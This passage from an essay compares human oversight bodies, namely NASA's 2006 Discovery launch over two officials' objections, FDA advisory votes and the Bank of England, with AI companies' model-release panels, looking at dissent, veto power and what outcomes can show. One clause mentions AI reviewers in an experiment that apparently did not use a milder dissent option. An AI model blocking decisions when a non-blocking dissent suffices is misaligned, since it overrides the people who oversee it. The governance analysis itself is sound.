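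NASA's administrator, Mike Griffin, approved the launch. Harwood's *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision* (2006) reports that Griffin disagreed with the rating of the foam as a probable cause of catastrophe. The government also wanted the space station finished and the shuttles retired by 2010, and Spaceflight Now quoted Griffin as saying that meeting this deadline would require "some programmatic risks".

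The two objectors had no power by the formal measure, because Griffin, the administrator, could proceed whatever they wrote on the certificate, and he did. Neither man tried to stop the flight, however, so the episode was not a failed veto. In a joint statement (NASA, 2006), they said the foam endangered the shuttle but not the safe return of the crew, who could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. By their account, Griffin accepted the risk of losing a vehicle.

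The two officials' vote resembles the middle option on the three-way ballot that Bouton and colleagues proposed, a dissent that counts as evidence but does not block. Unlike the AI reviewers in Ali's experiment, the officials used a milder option when they had one, and they explained publicly what would have led them to block. It is unknown what NASA would have done if they had believed the crew was in danger, which is the situation the technical authority existed for.

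The episode also shows that a later unanimous vote can hide earlier doubts. Twelve days after the review, 21 managers and engineers voted unanimously to go ahead, according to *NASA Clears Space Shuttle Discovery for Saturday Launch*. By then, Griffin had settled the question of the ramps.

Discovery flew in July 2006 and came back safely, which is weak evidence that Griffin was right. A shuttle with a 1% chance of disaster returns safely 99% of the time, and one with a 10% chance does so 90% of the time, so a single safe flight hardly helps to tell them apart. Similarly, if a company releases an AI system over its reviewers' objections and no visible harm follows, that is weak evidence that the company was right.

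### How far these records apply to AI

A release panel at an AI company makes too few major decisions for statistics like these. Suppose it reviews ten important models and approves them all. A board that refuses 2.4% of proposals, as the Italian committee did, would approve all ten 78% of the time, and a board that refuses a quarter would do so about 6% of the time. Ten approvals in a row would therefore be evidence that the panel is not very strict, but they would not show whether it is moderately careful or approves everything. Even with 298 votes, Daval and colleagues could not establish whether the advisers had influenced the FDA or merely agreed with it.

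AI review boards also get less evidence after they decide than drug regulators or central banks do. After the FDA turns down a drug, the maker can run another trial and reapply. Daval and colleagues found six drugs that lost a first committee vote and won a second, and the FDA approved all six. The Bank of England learns within a year or two how inflation moved, though not how it would have moved at a different interest rate. An AI company that withholds a model usually replaces it with a newer one, so nobody learns whether the withheld one was safe.

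Most of these bodies are also more independent of the proposer than an AI review panel is. Biogen did not appoint the FDA's advisers, and no commercial bank chooses who sets British interest rates. NASA is the closest to an AI company, because its administrator was responsible for both the flight schedule and the people who objected to the flight.

Publicity may change how people vote. The Bank of England published its members' votes the day after the August 2025 meeting ended, and FDA advisers vote in public. Members who must defend their votes publicly may take more care, or they may avoid being the only dissenter. On a private panel, a member can object without embarrassing the company, but the chief executive can also overrule that member without explaining why, whereas Griffin and Dunn both had to explain their decisions.
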